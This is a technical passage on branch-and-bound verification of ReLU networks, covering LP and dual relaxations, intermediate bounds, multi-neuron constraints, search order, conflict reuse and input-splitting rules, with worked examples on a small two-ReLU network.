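uδ = z − l(1 − δ), which gives δ = (z − l)/(u − l).

Substituting this value into h ≤ uδ gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. Dropping the requirement that δ be a whole number therefore gives exactly Planet's relaxation. At the LP solution (1, 0) of the running network, both δ values are 0.75, which matches neither state of a ReLU. Setting δ to 0 or 1 fixes the ReLU's state, so a mixed-integer solver that branches on δ performs a version of branch and bound that splits on ReLUs.

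The derivation also shows why the encoding needs good values of l and u. Some earlier encodings replaced both limits with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u. Relaxing δ then gives h ≤ (z + M)/2. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3, this limits h to 1.5 at z = 0, twice the 0.75 that the triangle allows. Both encodings are exact when δ is 0 or 1, but the single constant gives the solver a weaker starting bound.

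### A lower bound from one backward pass

Solving an LP for every subproblem is slow on large networks. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses the dual of the triangle LP to derive a bound fast enough to compute while training a network to be provably robust. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, so a verifier can choose the variables by a simple rule instead of optimising them.

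The method computes a lower bound by replacing ReLUs with straight lines, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If a ReLU output h has a negative weight in the current expression for the bound, the method replaces h with its upper limit, given by the top edge of the triangle. If the weight is positive, it uses the lower limit h ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. The expression then depends on that layer's inputs z, and therefore on the outputs h of the previous layer. Once it depends only on the network's inputs, setting each input to the end of its range that makes the expression lowest gives the bound.

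For a network with n affine layers, let z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k, where h_0 is the input and z_n is the output f. Write [v]₊ for max(v, 0) and [v]₋ for max(−v, 0). The pass starts from ν_n = −1 and computes

ν̂_k = W_{k+1}ᵀ ν_{k+1} for k = n − 1 down to 0.

The vector ν̂_k holds the weights on h_k with their signs reversed. Each hidden unit then gets its entry of ν_k from its own entry of ν̂_k:

- ν = 0 if the ReLU is always inactive (u ≤ 0)
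- ν = ν̂ if the ReLU is always active (l ≥ 0)
- ν = (u/(u − l))[ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋ if the ReLU is unfixed

With l_0 and u_0 as the limits of the input box, the lower bound on f is

−Σ ν_k·b_k − u_0·[ν̂_0]₊ + l_0·[ν̂_0]₋ + Σ l[ν]₊.

The first sum covers all n affine layers. The last sum covers the unfixed ReLUs and collects the constant terms of the sloping lines. It is never positive because l is negative for every unfixed ReLU.

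The usual choice is α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge of the triangle. On the running network, this slope is 1/2, and the pass gives ν̂_1 = (1, 1), ν_1 = (0.5, 0.5) and ν̂_0 = (1, 0). The biases contribute 2.6, the input box contributes −1 and each of the two ReLUs contributes −1, for a total of −0.4. This equals the LP bound because both ReLUs have negative weight, so the lower slope does not affect the bound.

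For max(x, 0.5 − x), the slope does matter. The ReLU's input, 2x − 0.5, ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so the usual slope is 0.375 and the bound is 0.0625. This bound proves the property but is well below the LP's 0.25. Setting α = 0.5 cancels the x terms and raises the bound to 0.25. In general, the best values of α recover the LP's minimum if both methods use the same intermediate bounds. Newer verifiers therefore tune the slopes by gradient ascent.

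| Lower bound | g (true minimum 0.6) | max(x, 0.5 − x) (true minimum 0.25) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.4 | −0.5 | one forward pass |
| Reluplex's relaxation | −1.4 | 0.25 | one LP |
| Wong and Kolter, usual slope | −0.4 | 0.0625 | one backward pass |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.4 | 0.25 | one LP |

The backward pass can also give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. For the output ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the slope of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.5, while interval arithmetic gives the correct minimum of 0. Neither bound takes much computation, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

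### Intermediate bounds

The triangle and the backward pass both need limits l and u on the input of every hidden unit. The tightness of these intermediate bounds largely determines the tightness of the final one. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where it allows h to be as high as −ul/(u − l) when the true value is 0. This gap shrinks to 0 as either limit approaches 0, and once a limit reaches 0 the ReLU is fixed to one linear piece.

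Bunel and colleagues compute intermediate bounds one layer at a time, as Planet does. The input box gives the limits for the first hidden layer. With triangles in place for that layer, an LP minimises and then maximises the input of each unit in the second layer. These bounds define the second layer's triangles, and the process repeats until a final LP minimises f. With the commercial solver Gurobi, they found it faster to build a new model for each subproblem, adding one layer at a time, than to start from the complete model. When a method needs only the final LP, it is faster to keep one model and update its constraints.

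Suppose we extend the running network with a second hidden layer that has a unit with input h1 + h2 − 3.2. Interval arithmetic limits h1 + h2 to at most 4, so this input could be as high as 0.8 and the ReLU is unfixed. The LP limits h1 + h2 to at most 3, so the input is at most −0.2. The ReLU is then always inactive, and the verifier never has to relax it or split on it.

The method of Wong and Kolter can also compute intermediate bounds by treating each hidden unit as the output of a smaller network. With the usual slopes, one backward pass gives both the lower and upper bounds for a unit, because flipping the sign of the starting value only flips the signs of all the ν vectors. But each unit needs its own pass, so bounding all the hidden units takes much more computation than bounding f alone.

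Intermediate bounds from the whole box remain valid after a split, because each subproblem covers only part of the box. Planet reuses a single approximation in this way. But the old triangles are wider than necessary, and keeping them can prevent the split from improving the bound. Suppose a verifier halves the running example's box at x1 = 0. In the half where x1 is positive, the old triangles still allow h1 + h2 to reach 3 at x1 = 1, so the bound on g stays at −0.4. In this half, z1 and z2 actually range from −1 to 2. Triangles with these limits give h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, which lowers the highest possible h1 + h2 to 8/3 and raises the bound on g to about −0.07.

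Bunel and colleagues measured this effect on trained networks. They centred a region on the input with the lowest output, shrank it repeatedly and computed the lower bound in two ways. One kept the original constraints and changed only the input limits, while the other rebuilt every triangle. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions. The advantage was larger on one of the deeper ACAS Xu networks, as expected, since looseness in one layer widens the triangles in every later layer.

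Rebuilding with LPs is slow. An ACAS Xu network has 250 units after the first hidden layer, which require 500 LPs before the final LP. The smaller convolutional digit classifier has 442 ReLUs after its first layer, which require 884. At the reported 0.17 seconds per LP for this network, those would take up to two and a half minutes for a single subproblem. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the LPs for early layers are smaller. In the same time, a verifier that solved only the final LP could bound several hundred subproblems.

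The variants therefore make different compromises. BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB use LPs for all intermediate bounds. BaBSR uses the tighter of the bounds from interval arithmetic and the backward pass, and solves an LP only for the final bound. BaBSRL does the same but also uses LPs for one layer, chosen according to the split. Bunel and colleagues note that the benefit is not proportional to the number of bounds a verifier updates, and they recommend choosing case by case.

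The kind of split also determines which bounds can improve. Narrowing an input's range can tighten the bounds at every layer with little computation. When a verifier fixes a ReLU as active or inactive, fast methods that propagate bounds forward can tighten them only in later layers, so Ferrari and colleagues leave the bounds unchanged up to and including the layer of the split. An LP can sometimes tighten bounds in earlier layers as well, because it enforces all the constraints at once.

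### Relaxing several ReLUs together

Even perfect intermediate bounds do not make the triangle relaxation exact. In the running example, the bounds of −2 and 2 on z1 and z2 are already the best possible, but the relaxation still gives a lower bound of −0.4 on g. The remaining error comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier, and overcoming it requires constraints that involve several ReLUs at once.

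One such constraint is enough here. Adding the two sloping lines gave h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ 2. To find the best constant for the right-hand side, consider the four combinations of states. With both ReLUs active, the left-hand side equals x1. With only the first active it equals x2, with only the second active it equals −x2, and with neither active it equals −x1. None of these exceeds 1 in the box, so

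h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

This limits h1 + h2 to at most 2 and gives g ≥ 0.6, the exact minimum, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting. The bound improves because z1 and z2 cannot both be 2. If they could vary independently between −2 and 2, the pair of triangles would already be the tightest convex region, and a joint constraint would not tighten it.

Bunel and colleagues suggested joint relaxations as a possible improvement in 2020, and two years later Ferrari and colleagues added them to branch and bound in a verifier called MN-BaB. On their deepest residual image classifier, MN-BaB proved robustness for 23 of 100 images, compared with 18 for β-CROWN, a leading verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately. Most of this gain depended on a new splitting score, which uses the joint constraints to choose the next split. With BaBSR's splitting score instead, MN-BaB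 proved only 19 images. On a small digit classifier, β-CROWN proved slightly more images than MN-BaB.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the constraints. The calculation above goes through four combinations for two ReLUs, and would go through 2^d for d ReLUs. The number of possible constraints also grows. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider constraints of the same form as the one above, in which each ReLU's term has a weight of −1, 0 or 1. Excluding constraints that involve fewer than two ReLUs leaves 3^d − 2d − 1 choices of weights, or 4 for two ReLUs, 20 for three and 72 for four.

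They solve this by relaxing only two or three units jointly. They choose these units from a single layer using a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits, reasoning that a unit worth splitting on probably has a loose separate relaxation. For each constraint, the method computes a constant under every combination of states and keeps the weakest, which is valid for all of them. LPs then use the new constraints to tighten the limits on individual units. All of this happens before the first split. Afterwards the verifier, Marabou, goes back to DeepPoly, a fast method that relaxes each unit separately and propagates linear bounds much as the backward pass does.

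Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries about fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of just under four hours per query. Marabou solved 301 queries with the partial joint relaxation and 202 with DeepPoly alone. When they generated joint constraints for nearly all the units, Marabou solved only 94, because computing the constraints took most of the time. On a network with products and softmax, however, the full version solved all 36 queries and the partial version solved 29.

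The gain over DeepPoly varied by network. Of the 99 additional queries solved, 65 came from one network with eight layers of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to 0. On the network that combined ordinary ReLUs with sign and maximum units, both versions solved 18 of 36 queries. The joint method also used a set of LPs that the DeepPoly baseline did not, so the totals do not separate the effect of the joint constraints from that of the LPs. For most of the networks, DeepPoly alone was faster on dozens of easy queries that didn't need the tighter bounds.

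## The search loop

A verifier that can bound any subproblem still needs rules for which subproblems to create, which to discard and when to stop. Bunel and colleagues give these rules in a short procedure, Algorithm 1. It doesn't specify how to pick, split or bound subproblems, so the same loop describes all their variants.

### Algorithm 1 step by step

The procedure keeps a list of open subproblems, each stored with its lower bound, and two numbers for the whole box. The global upper bound is the lowest output the verifier has computed so far on an actual input. The global lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the open subproblems. At the start, the list contains only the original problem, the global upper bound is +∞ and the global lower bound is −∞. The verifier then repeats these steps:

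1. Pick a subproblem and remove it from the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. Compute an upper and a lower bound on the minimum over each part.
4. If a part's upper bound is below the global upper bound, make it the new global upper bound, and remove every subproblem on the list that can no longer contain a lower output.
5. Add the part to the list if its lower bound is below the global upper bound, and discard it otherwise.
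6. After handling all the parts, set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list.

The loop ends when the two global bounds differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and the procedure returns the global upper bound.

Discarding a subproblem in step 4 or 5 is called pruning. If the verifier has already computed an output of 0.6, a part with a lower bound of 0.8 cannot contain the minimum. Step 6 can ignore the pruned parts because none of them contains an output below the global upper bound. If the list becomes empty, the global upper bound is the exact minimum.

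Bunel and colleagues require the parts in step 2 to cover the subproblem without overlapping, but soundness requires only that they cover it. For example, when a verifier cuts a box in half at x1 = 0, both halves usually include the points where x1 is 0, and this overlap is harmless.

As printed in the 2020 paper, the algorithm splits the original problem before computing any bound on it, so it makes at least one split even if a single bound would have proved the property. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, restate the algorithm so that it computes both bounds on the whole box before the loop begins. The example below follows their version.

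### Optimisation and decision

Run this way, the algorithm finds the minimum of the canonical output to within ε, so the user learns both whether the property is true and by what margin. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, and starting the global upper bound at 0 instead of +∞ turns the optimiser into a decision procedure.

The verifier can prune any part with a positive lower bound without first finding an input whose output is low enough. It stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative output, since that input is a counterexample. If the list of remaining parts becomes empty first, the box contains no counterexample and the property is true.

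In this mode, the printed stopping test can end the loop too early. With ε = 0.01, it would stop once the global lower bound reached −0.005, even though the subproblem with that bound might contain a counterexample. A decision procedure should therefore set ε to 0 or continue until the list is empty.

Parts with a lower bound of exactly 0 also need care, because step 5 discards them. This is correct for the non-strict property used by Lu and Kumar. For the strict property used by Bunel and colleagues, the verifier should keep these parts open and count an output of 0 as a violation.

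### The running example in five subproblems

In decision mode, a verifier can prove with two cuts that y > −2.6 for the network in the running example, y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). The lower bounds below are for g = y + 2.6 and come from triangle relaxations rebuilt for each subproblem.

The whole box has a lower bound of −0.4 and an evaluated output of 0.6. These values leave the property undecided, so the verifier splits the box at x1 = 0. In the half where x1 is at most 0, both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 1, and the lower bound is 1.267, so the verifier prunes this half.

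The other half, with a lower bound of −0.067, is the only subproblem left on the list, so the verifier picks it next and cuts it at x2 = 0. In the quarter where x2 is at least 0, x1 + x2 cannot be negative, so the first ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. The second ReLU's input now ranges only from −1 to 1. These changes raise the lower bound to 0.1. The other quarter is its mirror image, with the two ReLUs exchanged, so its lower bound is also 0.1. The verifier prunes both quarters, which empties the list and proves the property after five subproblems.

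| Subproblem | Lower bound | True minimum | Decision | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.4 | 0.6 | split | split |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1.267 | 1.6 | prune | prune |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −0.067 | 0.6 | split | split |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | prune | split |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | prune | split |

An optimiser would have to keep searching. It would also prune the half with a lower bound of 1.267, because it has already found an output of 0.6. But the two quarters have lower bounds of 0.1 and could still contain an output between 0.1 and 0.6, so the global bounds still differ by 0.5.

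Closing this gap takes far more work than proving the property did, because one of the ReLUs has an input of 0 at each of the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). That ReLU can be active or inactive inside any square the verifier cuts around the corner, however small. For a square with sides of length s, the lower bound is 0.6 − s/2. Halving both sides takes two cuts and only halves the gap. To reach a tolerance of 0.01, the verifier must shrink the sides of each square from 1 to 1/64, which takes 12 cuts per corner. If it cuts along x1 whenever the sides are equal, it can prune everything it cuts away. The 24 cuts create 48 more subproblems, for a total of 53.

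### Which subproblem to take next

In the running example, there was never a choice of which subproblem to take next, because the list always contained only one until the quarters finished the proof. On larger problems, the list can contain thousands. The implementation by Bunel and colleagues picks the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. ReluVal and its successor Neurify simply enumerate the subproblems. Reluplex and Planet leave the order to their satisfiability solvers, which, as far as Bunel and colleagues could tell, do not prioritize any subproblem.

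Taking the smallest lower bound first is a good rule for optimisation. The smallest lower bound on the list can't exceed the true minimum, so this rule never splits a subproblem whose lower bound is above the minimum, as other orders can. Suppose the verifier had evaluated the running network only at (0, 0), where g is 2.6. The half with a lower bound of 1.267 would then stay on the list, and a verifier using another order might waste time splitting it. The rule also raises the global lower bound as quickly as the splits allow. This is useful if time runs out, because the global lower bound is a guaranteed limit on how badly the property can fail.

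Depth-first search, which always continues with the most recent subproblem, uses less memory. If each split creates two parts, the list holds at most one waiting subproblem per level, plus the current one. Splitting on the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network therefore leaves at most 301 subproblems open at a time. A first-in-first-out queue searches the tree level by level, so the number of open subproblems can double at each level.

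In decision mode, the search order usually doesn't affect the number of subproblems when the property is true. The threshold is fixed at 0, so whether the verifier splits a subproblem depends only on that subproblem's lower bound. As long as the choice of split also depends only on the subproblem, every order visits the same tree. When the property is false, the search ends at the first counterexample, and a good order can reach it after visiting a small fraction of the tree.

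The property y > −1.9 shows how bounds can guide this search. It is false on the running network, and its counterexamples fill about 2.6% of the box. They all lie in the half where x1 is positive, which has a lower bound of −0.77, and they fill about 5% of that half. The other half has a lower bound of 0.57 and contains none. Here, evaluating the LP's solution on the whole box finds a counterexample without any split, but on a network with thousands of ReLUs the LP's solution is often not a counterexample even when one exists nearby. Planet gains little from a good search order because it reports a counterexample only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU.

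### Searching for counterexamples first

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, built a verifier called Oliva that picks the subproblem most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each open subproblem by

λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(p/p_min),

where depth is the number of ReLUs the search has fixed, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's lower bound and p_min is the most negative lower bound. A very negative bound suggests that the network may really violate the property there. Depth counts because fixing more ReLUs leaves less relaxation error, so a bound that is still negative deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real violation.

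With λ = 0, the search picks the subproblem with the smallest lower bound, as Bunel and colleagues did, and with λ = 1 it is depth-first. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5. A second version of Oliva uses an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some unpromising moves early on. It sometimes chooses between the two branches of a split at random, but less often as the search proceeds.

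They tested both versions of Oliva on 690 robustness properties of five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They chose the size of the input box so that every property required at least one split. The version without randomness solved 539 properties, while the same verifier with a first-in-first-out queue solved 276. Its median speedup over the queue was 2.2, the mean was 7.3 and the maximum was 81, but in the worst case it was about 50 times slower. As the argument above predicts, the gains came from false properties, and the two verifiers took about the same time on true ones. The random version solved 510 properties, including 11 that the other version missed.

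The queue is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe it as classic branch and bound and cite the 2020 paper for it, but that paper's implementation takes the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first. In their test of λ on 25 properties of one network, the mean speedup over the queue was between 3.4 and 4.7 for every value from 0 to 1. This suggests that picking the smallest bound, or going depth first, would have produced most of the gain on those properties.

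Zhang and colleagues also report that Oliva solved more of the 690 properties than the 307 solved by α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that has won VNN-COMP. The only hardware they list is a machine with an eight-core CPU, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it gets much of its speed from bounding many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. The results also depend on the choice of properties, because a search order designed to find counterexamples helps little when most of the properties are true. When Ren and colleagues compared the two verifiers on 500 properties of the same five networks, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva proved 284 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 364.

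### Skipping subproblems on the way down

Verifying a true property faster requires computing fewer bounds or computing each one faster, whatever order the search follows. Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, reduces the number of bounds. On a path from the whole problem down to a pruned subproblem, the lower bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. An ordinary search bounds every subproblem along the way, although the proof uses only the positive bound at the end. BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once and tries to skip straight to the depth where the bound becomes positive, which Ren and colleagues call the verdict boundary.

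One version doubles the length of its jumps until it reaches a positive bound, then uses binary search to find the shallowest depth with a positive bound. The other predicts that depth from the bounds it has already computed. If the original problem has a lower bound of p₀ and the subproblem at depth t has a lower bound of p, a straight line through the two values reaches 0 at depth

t·p₀/(p₀ − p).

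For example, if the bound rises from −2 to −1 over the first four splits, the next attempt is at depth 8. Binary search again finds the exact depth.

Suppose the bound first becomes positive at depth 8. The verifier has then ruled out one combination of eight ReLU states, and it must add eight subproblems to the list to cover the combinations it skipped. There is one for each split on the path, which keeps the states fixed before that split and reverses the state chosen there. The proof remains sound because these subproblems and the pruned one together cover the original problem. Stopping at depth 12 would have left 12 subproblems to check, so it is worth finding the shallowest depth at which the bound is positive.

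The method works best if bounds never fall along a path. They cannot fall if each split only tightens the relaxation, but α,β-CROWN tunes its lower slopes separately for each subproblem and sometimes produces a worse bound than before the split. Ren and colleagues found that bounds never fell on 97% to 99% of paths in four of the five networks and on 72% in the fifth. A fall in the bound doesn't affect soundness, but it can mislead the search for the boundary.

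Compared with α,β-CROWN, the predictive version reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. On individual problems, the change ranged from 44.7% less time to 16.7% more. It proved 373 of the 500 properties, 9 more than α,β-CROWN. The doubling version saved only about 4% on average. Most of the savings came from long paths. In one problem, on paths with 16 to 40 splits, the predictive version needed an average of 6.3 bounds to find the boundary, compared with 11.2 for the doubling version. If most paths are short, there is little to skip, and overshooting the boundary can add more time than skipping saves.

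### Reusing what earlier searches ruled out

A verifier prunes a subproblem when it has shown that no counterexample has that combination of ReLU states. Reluplex and Planet also use conflict analysis, a technique from satisfiability solving, to try to rule out other combinations. Suppose a verifier has fixed ReLUs A, B and C before pruning, but the states of A and C alone exclude a counterexample. It can record these two states as a conflict and skip any later subproblem that contains both, whatever the state of B.

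Recording all three states would not help the same search. Every other branch has the opposite state at the split where it separates from the pruned branch, so the full combination never occurs again. A new search may split on the ReLUs in a different order, in which case even the full combination can be useful.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry conflicts over from one search to the next. This is sound if both searches use the same network and every counterexample to the later property is also a counterexample to the earlier one. This holds when the input box shrinks or the property becomes easier to satisfy. On the running network, for example, no counterexample to y > −2.6 has the first ReLU inactive, because the second ReLU alone cannot bring y below −2. This conflict remains valid if the inputs range only from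 −0.5 to 0.5, or if the property becomes y > −3. It fails if the inputs range from −3 to 3, since at (3, −3) the first ReLU is inactive and y is −6.

During the new search, a satisfiability solver stores the old conflicts and compares them with the states fixed so far. If a subproblem contains a whole conflict, the verifier prunes that subproblem. If it contains all but one of the states in a conflict, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite state, so the verifier can fix it without a split. These checks work with both depth-first and smallest-bound-first search.

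Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to the Marabou verifier and tested it on tasks that need many related searches. One task used binary search on the size of the input box to find how much an image of a digit can change before the network labels it differently. If a search finds a counterexample at a radius of 0.1, the next search, at 0.05, can reuse the conflicts from 0.1. If the property holds at 0.05, the next search, at 0.075, can reuse the conflicts from 0.1 but not those from 0.05. Over 1,000 images, reuse reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185.

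The gain was larger when the searches came from cutting an input box. Marabou tried to verify a box by splitting on ReLUs. If it ran out of time, the procedure cut the box in half along its longest edge and tried each half with a longer limit. Each half lies inside the original box, so Marabou can reuse all the conflicts from the failed attempt. On 491 queries about a controller for spacecraft docking, reusing them reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. Elsaleh and colleagues left out another 189 queries that Marabou had solved without cutting the box, since there was nothing to reuse.

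Inherited conflicts rarely took effect. On average, they pruned the tree or forced a state 8.2 times per image in the digit task and 1.7 times per query in the docking task. A single pruning near the top of the tree can remove many subproblems, which may be why so few were enough. A third task was to find the smallest set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Reuse made little difference there, reducing the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, and only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later search could use.

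## Splitting the input box

In the running example, the verifier cut the box at x1 = 0 and then at x2 = 0. If it had started with x2, the proof would have taken seven subproblems instead of five. A verifier that splits the input box needs a rule for choosing which coordinate to cut, and the variants of this method differ mainly in that rule.

### Bisection and the longest-edge rule

Suppose coordinate i of a box ranges from l_i to u_i. Bisection along coordinate i cuts the box at the midpoint,

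m = (l_i + u_i)/2.

In one half, coordinate i ranges from l_i to m, and in the other, from m to u_i. The other coordinates keep their limits.

BaB, the simplest of Bunel and colleagues' input-splitting variants, bisects the box along the coordinate with the largest width u_i − l_i. This longest-edge rule takes almost no computation because it ignores the network, but it depends on the units of the inputs. If a distance ranges from 400 to 10,000 and an angle from −π to π, the rule halves the distance 11 times before it first cuts the angle, so the inputs need scaling to comparable ranges first.

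Input splitting is also easy to implement, since each half differs from the original problem only in the limits on one input. Each half always contains inputs, whereas fixing a ReLU's state adds a constraint on a hidden unit that sometimes no input in the subproblem satisfies. The verifier then has to detect that the subproblem is empty.

### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

Each half lies inside the original box, so every hidden unit's true range on the half is no wider than on the whole box. The range between the computed limits is also no wider, whether the limits come from interval arithmetic or from LPs with triangles rebuilt for the half. Narrower limits on the first hidden layer shrink its triangles, which narrows the limits on the second layer, and so on up to the output.

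A cut can therefore fix a ReLU deep in the network without any decision about that ReLU. Suppose the running network had a second hidden layer containing a unit with input h1 + h2 − 2.2. On the whole box, the triangles give h1 + h2 an upper bound of 3, so this input could be as high as 0.8 and the ReLU is unfixed. In the half where x1 is at most 0, the bound drops to 4/3, so the input is at most about −0.867 and the ReLU is always inactive, even though both first-layer ReLUs are still unfixed.

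With interval arithmetic, smaller boxes give tighter bounds even when every ReLU is already fixed. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives an example in which a network computes a steering angle from x, between 4 and 6, and y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, both always positive, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the angle is at most 20. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so its upper limit on the angle is 27 − 5 = 22. Splitting the box at y = 3 gives upper limits of 16 and 20 on the two halves, which proves the property. Splitting at x = 5 instead gives 20 and 21, which isn't enough to prove it. The true output is x + 2y, which never exceeds 16, and a method that tracks linear expressions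 finds this without splitting.

If a box lies entirely inside one of the network's linear pieces, every ReLU has a single state there and the LP bound is exact, provided the intermediate bounds are tight enough to show it. Boxes on a boundary between pieces, like the squares at the corners of the running example, may never become exact, but their bounds still improve as they shrink. With each coordinate cut into N equal parts, the ReluVal paper shows that the error in the output range from interval arithmetic is at most

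2L·w/N,

where w is the width of the original box and L limits how fast the computed output range can widen as the input range widens. Doubling N halves this limit on the error.

### BaBSB: trying every coordinate

BaBSB replaces the longest-edge rule with a trial of every possible bisection. To split a box with d coordinates, it takes these steps:

1. For each coordinate i, bisect the box along i.
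2. Compute a lower bound on the output for each half, using the fast backward pass of Wong and Kolter.
3. Give coordinate i the smaller of its two bounds as a score.
4. Bisect along the coordinate with the highest score.
5. Compute the intermediate bounds and the final lower bound of both halves again, this time with LPs.

The fast bounds affect only the choice of cut. A poor estimate can waste a split, but it can't make the verifier discard a box that contains a counterexample, because the verifier prunes using the LP bounds from the last step.

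On the running network, the fast bounds equal the LP bounds, so cutting x1 gives bounds of −0.067 and 1.267 for the two halves, as in the earlier proof. Cutting x2 gives −0.067 for both halves. The smaller bound is −0.067 either way, so the two coordinates tie. They also tie under the longest-edge rule because their edges have the same length.

The tie matters because the two choices lead to proofs of different lengths. Start with x2 and take the half where it is at least 0. There z1 ranges from −1 to 2 and z2 from −2 to 1, so the triangles give

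h1 + h2 ≤ 2(z1 + 1)/3 + (z2 + 2)/3 = x1 + (x2 + 4)/3.

The right-hand side reaches 8/3 at (1, 1), so the bound on g is 2.6 − 8/3, or about −0.067. The half where x2 is at most 0 mirrors this one, so it has the same bound. The verifier can't prune either half, and x1 is now the longest edge of both.

Cutting the upper half at x1 = 0 produces two quarters. The five-subproblem proof also reached the quarter where x1 is at least 0. Its lower bound of 0.1 follows from

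h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (3x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which is at most 2.5. Where x1 is at most 0, the second ReLU is always inactive and z1 ranges from −1 to 1. Now h1 is at most (z1 + 1)/2, which cannot exceed 1, so the lower bound is 1.6. The lower half gives the same pair of bounds. The verifier prunes all four quarters, for a total of one box, two halves and four quarters, or seven subproblems.

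Cutting x1 leaves less work than cutting x2 because the lowest outputs are on the edge x1 = 1. A cut on x1 keeps that whole edge in one half, so the verifier can discard the other half at once, whereas a cut on x2 divides the edge between the halves and both need more work.

BaBSB can also differ from the longest-edge rule after a good first cut. In the half where x1 is positive, the longest edge is x2, and cutting it gives both pieces a bound of 0.1. BaBSB also tries cutting x1 at 0.5, which gives bounds of 0.8 and 0.2. It chooses this cut because the smaller bound, 0.2, is larger than 0.1. Either cut finishes the proof after five subproblems, but BaBSB's would also have proved a slightly stronger property.

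### The minimum, the maximum and the product

Bunel and colleagues mention that step 3 could use the larger of the two bounds, or their product, instead of the smaller bound. The maximum breaks the tie correctly on the running network, because 1.267 is greater than −0.067. When the maximum is high, the verifier can often discard one half immediately.

The maximum rule works poorly when one half is easy to verify only because of a term that the relaxation already handles exactly. For example, if we add a third input x3, between 0 and 1, and add 5·x3 to the output, the lower bound on the whole box is still −0.4, at x3 = 0. Cutting x3 at 0.5 raises the bound to 2.1 for the upper half but leaves it at −0.4 for the lower half. The maximum rule selects this cut over cutting x1, although the lower half is no closer to a proof than the original box was. The minimum rule ranks x3 last because cutting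 it doesn't raise the lower of the two bounds.

Multiplying the raw bounds can favor the worse cut, because two negative bounds have a positive product. On the running network, the products are −0.084 for x1 and 0.004 for x2, so the rule would choose x2. Multiplying the gains over the original bound of −0.4 works better. Cutting x1 gains 1/3 in one half and 5/3 in the other, for a product of 0.556. Cutting x2 gains 1/3 in each half, for a product of 0.111, so the rule chooses x1.

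### Choosing a cut without trying them all

Several methods score the coordinates from information about the current box. ReluVal uses gradients. It starts from the output and works backwards through the layers, keeping an interval for each derivative. A ReLU has derivative 1 if it is always active and 0 if it is always inactive, and ReluVal uses the interval from 0 to 1 if it is unfixed. The result limits the derivative of the output f with respect to each input. ReluVal then computes

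S_i = (largest possible |∂f/∂x_i|)·(u_i − l_i)

and bisects along the coordinate with the largest value. Interval analysts call S_i the smear. It doesn't depend on the units of the input, because changing the units multiplies the width and divides the derivative by the same number.

On the running network, the derivative lies between −2 and 0 for x1 and between −1 and 1 for x2. Both widths are 2, so the smears are 4 and 2, and ReluVal would choose x1. (ReluVal's printed pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative's interval instead of its largest absolute value. Taken literally, it would score x1 at 0 here and choose x2.)

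The same intervals can show that some cuts are unnecessary. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign in the box, the output is monotone in that input and has a minimum at one end of that input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end points. On the running network, the derivative with respect to x1 is never positive, so the output has a minimum at x1 = 1. With x1 set to 1, both ReLUs are active for every x2 and g is exactly 0.6, which proves the property without any bisection.

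In tests on ACAS Xu, choosing cuts by smear instead of taking the inputs in sequence reduced the average depth of ReluVal's search tree by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes can double with each level, so removing five levels from a full tree leaves about one box in 32. The tests compared smear only with a fixed sequence, so they don't show how much using gradients improves on the longest-edge rule.

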